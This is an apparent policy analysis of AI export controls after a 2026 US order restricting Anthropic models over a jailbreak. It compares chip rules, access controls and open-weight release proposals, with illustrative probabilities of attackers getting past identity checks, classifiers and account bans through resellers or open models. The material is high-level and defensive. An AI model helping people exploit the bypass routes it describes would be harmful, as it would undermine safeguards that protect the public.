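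Much of the political shift began before the June order, which confirmed an existing fear that Washington would change its rules or restrict access. CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (February 2026) found many countries already hedging against that possibility. That month, delegates from over 100 countries adopted a declaration that defined AI sovereignty as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms. In April, Chatham House called the combination of looser chip rules from the administration and pressure from Congress for tighter ones "the worst of both worlds" for partners in the supply chain.

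The most direct report about companies comes from the security executive Alex Stamos, who told The Verge that American firms were rushing to sign backup contracts for open-weight models with suppliers outside the United States, though he gave no figures. Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality, but this doesn't show how many firms followed the advice.

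A simple calculation suggests why companies would arrange backups before switching models permanently. If a company loses $20,000 for each day without its model, an 18-day shutdown costs it $360,000. A backup that costs $60,000 a year then pays for itself if the yearly chance of such a shutdown exceeds one in six. For a contract that costs $6,000 a year, the threshold is one in 60. But if the company switched permanently to a model that earned it $1,000 less each day, it would lose $365,000 a year, more than it would lose from one such shutdown every year.

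Open models could also gain from the distrust. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over a year, and that developers have built more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. It predicts that restricting American open-weight releases would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones. Many downloads never lead to a product, though, and the figures don't show how much of the demand came from fear of American controls, since Chinese models are also free and easy to adapt.

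The failure of an earlier attempt to escape American control is a reason to be cautious about such predictions. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran, Britain, France and Germany set up a payment channel called INSTEX in 2019 so that their companies could keep trading with Iran. It completed one transaction, and its owners closed it in 2023. Political anger alone doesn't produce a working alternative, though replacing an American AI supplier could be easier because working alternatives already exist.

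### The case for flexibility

A government could reasonably sell a chip and restrict a model, because the two pose different risks. An H200 adds to China's computing power but doesn't find software flaws by itself, while a jailbroken Mythos-class model could help an attacker the same day. This argument would be more convincing if the June order had been aimed only at criminals. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China would obtain the models, and a rival's military is also a main concern of the chip controls. Because the aims overlapped, the different treatment of China and Norway still needs an explanation.

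Bargaining also requires flexibility, since a control that a government can never lift gives the target no reason to concede. The affiliates rule is the best example. On 9 October 2025, ten days after the rule took effect, China announced broad new export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Under the November deal, China suspended those controls and the United States suspended the affiliates rule. American industry gained from the exchange.

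Beijing learned that it could get a security rule suspended by threatening supplies. That makes the next American control less credible, unless officials explain beforehand which controls they are willing to trade. It also makes it harder to ask the Netherlands to give up sales of chipmaking machines for security reasons, much as grain sales weakened Reagan's case on the pipeline.

The Cipher Brief describes the administration's bet that controlled sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, with a 25% share of the revenue for the US government, will preserve some leverage over China. A company that expects to buy Nvidia chips next year has less reason to pay for Huawei's. But Beijing reportedly discouraged state-linked firms from buying the H200, which suggests that it doesn't want them to depend on a supply that Washington can stop. China's drive for self-sufficiency predates the controls, so American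 inconsistency is at most part of the reason for it. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, prefers a fixed rule that bars chips above a certain performance level for users in countries of concern, whatever their stated use.

A quick reversal can also be a sensible correction. Keeping the June order in place to look consistent would have prolonged the harm to defenders and customers. Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) dates the revocation to 30 June, 18 days after the order took effect. Governments rarely correct a bad export rule that fast, and repairing the intrusion software rules took years.

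A correction restores confidence if outsiders can use it to predict the next decision. The June correction did not let them do that. Anthropic had added a classifier against Amazon's technique, so Commerce could have announced that it would act against serious jailbreaks and relent once the developer fixed them. Hoefer notes that CAISI already tests leading models, but that no published standard connects its findings to restrictions. The November chip rule is more predictable because it has a numerical threshold, and BIS will accept public comments until 19 January 2027. However, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Morrison Foerster also warn that BIS used the rule to make contestable assertions about the legal status of existing data centres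 that serve Chinese companies. A company that relied on the old rules may now have to defend what it did under them.

### Export powers as discipline

Some officials have openly described export controls as a way to make American companies cooperate. When asked in October 2026 whether they were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said they were. By his account, reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic refused in June to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. Michael added that people could count on the president to "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

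His account matches what the White House adviser David Sacks said in June, but it fits less well with Lutnick's letter, which was based on a risk from foreign military intelligence. The Export Control Reform Act limits export controls to what is necessary for national security or foreign policy. Disciplining an uncooperative company is not among those purposes, though a company's refusal to withdraw a dangerous model could create a security risk.

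Anthropic had clashed with the Pentagon before the June order. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label historically used for firms beholden to Beijing or Moscow, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*. Former CIA director Michael Hayden and several retired officers called the designation a category error. This does not prove that the June order was a punishment. Amazon had raised a specific technical concern, and Commerce lifted the order within three weeks. But a company with a history of disputes has reason to suspect that its relations with officials affected the outcome. Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

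Michael has a point that the government needs some way to stop a developer that refuses to withdraw a dangerous model. Anthropic agrees, and asked in June for a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear" and based on technical facts. After what happened to Anthropic, other developers have good reason to believe the government's threat, but they know much less about how to avoid it. A credible threat needs both, and Schelling thought governments tend to neglect the second.

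That uncertainty could make safety reporting worse. Michael is also a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, where he is responsible for how AI companies report incidents. A developer that finds a jailbreak in its own model now has to weigh telling the government against possibly losing the model for weeks. Anthropic has promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, but a company that has made no such promise may decide to put less effort into finding them.

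## How can the controls be combined?

Adding a control helps only if an attacker has to get past it as well as the existing ones. A hosted model with an identity check, a classifier and account monitoring is much harder to misuse than one with a classifier alone, but someone who downloads an equally capable open-weight model avoids all three.

### Obstacles and routes

Suppose an attacker wants a working exploit from a hosted model. The numbers in this example are illustrative. He has a 40% chance of passing the identity check, a 50% chance of getting his request past the classifier, and a 50% chance of finishing before the host closes his account. He has to manage all three. If the chances are independent, he succeeds with a probability of

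0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1.

Three fairly weak obstacles in a row therefore block direct access nine times out of ten.

He could instead buy access from a reseller, who has already passed the identity check and opens a new account whenever the host closes one. Only the classifier still stands in his way, so the controls block this route half the time. If controls block the available routes independently with probabilities b1, b2 and so on, the chance that at least one route is open is

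1 − (b1 × b2 × …).

For direct and resold access together, that is 1 − (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.55.

Open models are a third possible route. If the attacker can run an open model that can do the task, the probability of blocking this route is 0, and his chance of access is 1 − (0.9 × 0.5 × 0) = 1. If no open model can do the task, that probability is 1, and his chance of access stays at 0.55.

The formula also shows where extra effort helps most. Blocking direct access 99% of the time instead of 90% lowers the total only from 0.55 to about 0.5, whereas blocking resold access 90% of the time instead of 50% lowers it to 0.19. Neither improvement hinders this attacker once a capable open model exists.

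The costs of defeating different controls add up only if an attacker has to get past all of them. An attacker who can choose between routes pays only for the cheapest. Making a hosted model cost $50,000 to jailbreak hardly raises the price of an attack if an open model can do the same job for $1,000.

The June 2026 order closed one route to AI capabilities but left others open, including GPT-5.5. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* concludes from the order's reversal that such a restriction is hard to sustain while people can get comparable capabilities elsewhere. That may be right in general, but the reversal is weak evidence for it because Anthropic had also added a safeguard by then.

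### When the chances are not independent

In the example, an attacker faces the same classifier whether he uses direct or resold access. He needs a good jailbreak to get past it, and the same jailbreak works on both kinds of account. Everybody who could succeed directly could therefore also succeed through a reseller, so the chance of access is 0.5 instead of 0.55.

That is a small difference, but the shared obstacle changes which improvement is worth making. If the host cuts the pass rate at the identity check from 40% to 10%, the overall chance stays at 50% because resellers get round the check. Cutting the pass rate at the classifier from 50% to 10% lowers the overall chance to 10%.

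Combined controls can be much weaker than they look if the same attackers can beat all of them. Suppose three controls each stop 80% of attackers. If the chances are independent, one attacker in 125 gets through all three (0.2^3 = 0.008), but if the same skilled fifth of attackers can beat every control, one in five gets through. An intelligence service that sets up front companies to open accounts can probably also use them to rent chips. If the White House's accusation against Moonshot is true, one company got round both the chip controls and Anthropic's access rules.

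When an attacker has alternative routes, the defender benefits if the obstacles work alike. Suppose each DNA synthesis company refuses a dangerous order nine times in ten, and a buyer tries ten companies. If the companies decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65. If all ten use the same screening software and always reach the same decision, the chance is only 0.1.

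These probabilities all change as people respond to the controls. When a host closes accounts, resellers gain customers and can afford better disguises. But blocking one route can also hinder another. Several laboratories that publish open models have trained them on answers from hosted models, so a host that stops this copying may also delay the open model that would make its access controls pointless.

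### Five proposals

Chatham House recommends governing AI "through layers". It suggests compute thresholds that limit who can train powerful models, restrictions on which queries people can run on a model and at what scale, and identity checks for anyone who uses frontier systems through the cloud. It argues that an adversary would find it significantly harder to get round all three than one or two.

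This reasoning applies to a state that wants to train its own frontier model and learn from American ones, since it needs both chips and access. It applies much less to a criminal, who can use a model that somebody has already published instead of training one. Chatham House admits that if countries act alone, people will exploit the gaps between their rules, and that the controls will last only as long as Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them. It therefore also wants like-minded states to diversify their infrastructure. That would protect them from another sudden American cutoff, but every additional provider gives attackers another route unless it applies the same checks.

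Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer now at the Law Reform Institute, argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still reduce these risks, "but only at the right chokepoints". The record of the past two years favours acting before a model is published. A government can still limit the chips that will train the next open model, or act against a laboratory that copies hosted models on a large scale, but neither measure affects Kimi K3, which people have already downloaded.

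Export law also deals with foreigners and foreign destinations, so it does little to stop an attacker in the United States who runs an open model at home. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* describes one side of the American debate as focused on Chinese misuse of American open models, a focus that leaves out domestic attackers.

Even against a rival state, export controls mostly gain time. Stout cites research by Ernest Liu and three colleagues on the "China Rule" of 2007, which covered goods for military use. They found that the rule reduced imports of the targeted goods in the short term, but that the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. A delay of a few years can still be worthwhile if the country imposing the controls uses the time well.

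Stout wants the United States to abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims and to rely more on the companies that provide access to models. He calls these companies the likely "least-cost avoiders", a term from the economic analysis of law for whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. He also wants laboratories to improve their security and someone to monitor the physical infrastructure.

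His plan includes keeping open models widely available, because defenders need them too. He argues that a $200-a-month frontier subscription can't protect billions of devices, whereas a free model running locally could check emails for phishing or review a computer's logs. He adds that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, open-sourced the flaw-finding systems from its AI Cyber Challenge partly for this reason.

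Stout would strengthen the controls on direct and resold access but leave the third route open. The developer may be able to control that route most easily, by acting before it publishes the weights. Tech Policy Press similarly argues that banning open models would be "a terrible idea", but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels.

*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, sets out how a developer could decide what to publish. Tests against specific threats would determine how openly it releases each model:

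- Most models would stay open to everybody.
- If a frontier model exceeded a risk threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank already vet researchers in this way.
- Other people could experiment with a risky model in a sandbox, a closed environment that lets them use it without obtaining the weights.
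- Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

Government institutes would develop the thresholds and test methods. A developer might have to present a safety case, which makes precise claims about a model's safety and gives the evidence and arguments for them.

*Beyond the Binary* also gives a good argument against relying on this system. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might give serious help with weapons. DeepSeek updated its open R1 model in May of that year, and by July the update outperformed Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous. But the example shows how attackers can get around one company's precautions by using a comparable model from another developer. The tiers therefore restrict attackers only as much as the most permissive of these developers does.

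The tiers also raise the question of who bears the burden of proof. *Beyond the Binary* says a developer should open a model only when there is credible evidence that it can manage the risks. *Responsibility follows control* would put the burden on the regulator, who could block a release only by showing that safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. The two approaches would lead to the same decision about a plainly dangerous model, but to different decisions whenever tests were inconclusive, which is common in biology.

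The last proposal puts most of the effort outside AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation called STABL and argue for a broad range of defences. They call resilience the most neglected of these and want it to become central. Resilience includes patched software, tested backups and the capacity to make vaccines quickly.

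They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, the arithmetic supports their approach, because a defence at the target obstructs an attacker however he gets access to a model. The attacker in the earlier example has a 0.55 chance of access when no open model can help him. If an open model can, his access is certain, but patches and alarms may still stop the attack. These defences need to stop only 45% of such attacks to do as well as the hosted-model controls would have done without the open model.

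However, Kapoor and colleagues also argue that human and organisational change limits how fast AI transforms society, an idea they take from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). The same limit applies to defence, because hospitals and water companies have to change before they become more resilient, while attackers can adopt new software without a committee's approval. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find that operators of American critical infrastructure are already adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks, so organisations can evidently adopt a tool quickly when it saves them money but take longer to protect it.

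Funding for resilience may be less of an obstacle than it was. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, according to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, though the commitment alone doesn't fix weaknesses such as unpatched hospital computers. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a more basic objection, that Narayanan and Kapoor underrate how much superintelligent AI could change. If so, institutional improvements that take many years might come too late.

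### Which threats each proposal addresses

The ratings below are rough judgements of how much each proposal would help if governments and companies carried it out competently.

| Proposal | Layer it relies on | Rival state | Organised criminals | Lone actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered controls (Chatham House) | Hardware and access | Moderate, since it slows training and copying | Low once an open model can do the task | Low once an open model can do the task |
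| Export controls at selected points (Khawam) | Depends on the points chosen | Moderate, since it buys time | Low, though it may delay the next open model | Very low, especially inside the United States |
| Policing by API providers (Stout) | Access | Low to moderate, since a state can keep opening accounts | Moderate on hosted models, none on open ones | High on hosted models, none on open ones |
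| Tiered release (*Beyond the Binary*) | Weights and capabilities | Low, since a state can train its own model | Moderate if all leading developers take part | High if all leading developers take part |
| Resilience (Kapoor and colleagues) | None of the four, since it works at the target | Low to moderate, since a state can keep trying | High against familiar kinds of attack | High against familiar hacking, uncertain in biology |

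Lone actors usually have less money and fewer false identities than criminal groups, so access controls stop them more often. A lone actor can still use an open model if he or she finds one hosting company that doesn't check its customers.

### What the proposals disagree about

None of the five approaches depends on recalling weights already published. They are also easier to combine than their supporters' disagreements suggest. Stout's proposed account monitoring would serve as one of Chatham House's layers, and *Beyond the Binary* recommends investing in societal preparedness alongside its tiers. Chatham House and Stout both doubt that chip controls can hold China back for good. Chatham House would still keep export controls as one tool among several, while Stout regards the chip restrictions as an expensive way to delay China.

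Much of the remaining disagreement is about a fact: how long a dangerous capability stays out of open models after the first closed model has it. Suppose that access controls keep an attacker's chance at 0.55 until an open model catches up, and that it is 1 from then on. If catching up takes ten months, his average chance over the first year is

(10 × 0.55 + 2 × 1) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.63.

If it takes two months, the average is about 0.93, and the access controls have achieved very little.

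Stout thinks open models may trail closed ones by quarters rather than years, and the tests of hacking ability support him. Kapoor and colleagues base their research agenda on the expectation that capable models will stay widely available. Chatham House's layers and the stricter tiers of *Beyond the Binary* are much more useful if the gap between open and closed models is long. The gap could be long in biology, though the evidence is thin.

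The value of a delay also depends on how quickly defenders use it. Four months' warning is very useful to a software company that repairs its flaws within weeks, but almost useless to a hospital that replaces its systems every ten years. The hospital would also be among the last to benefit from a programme to improve resilience.
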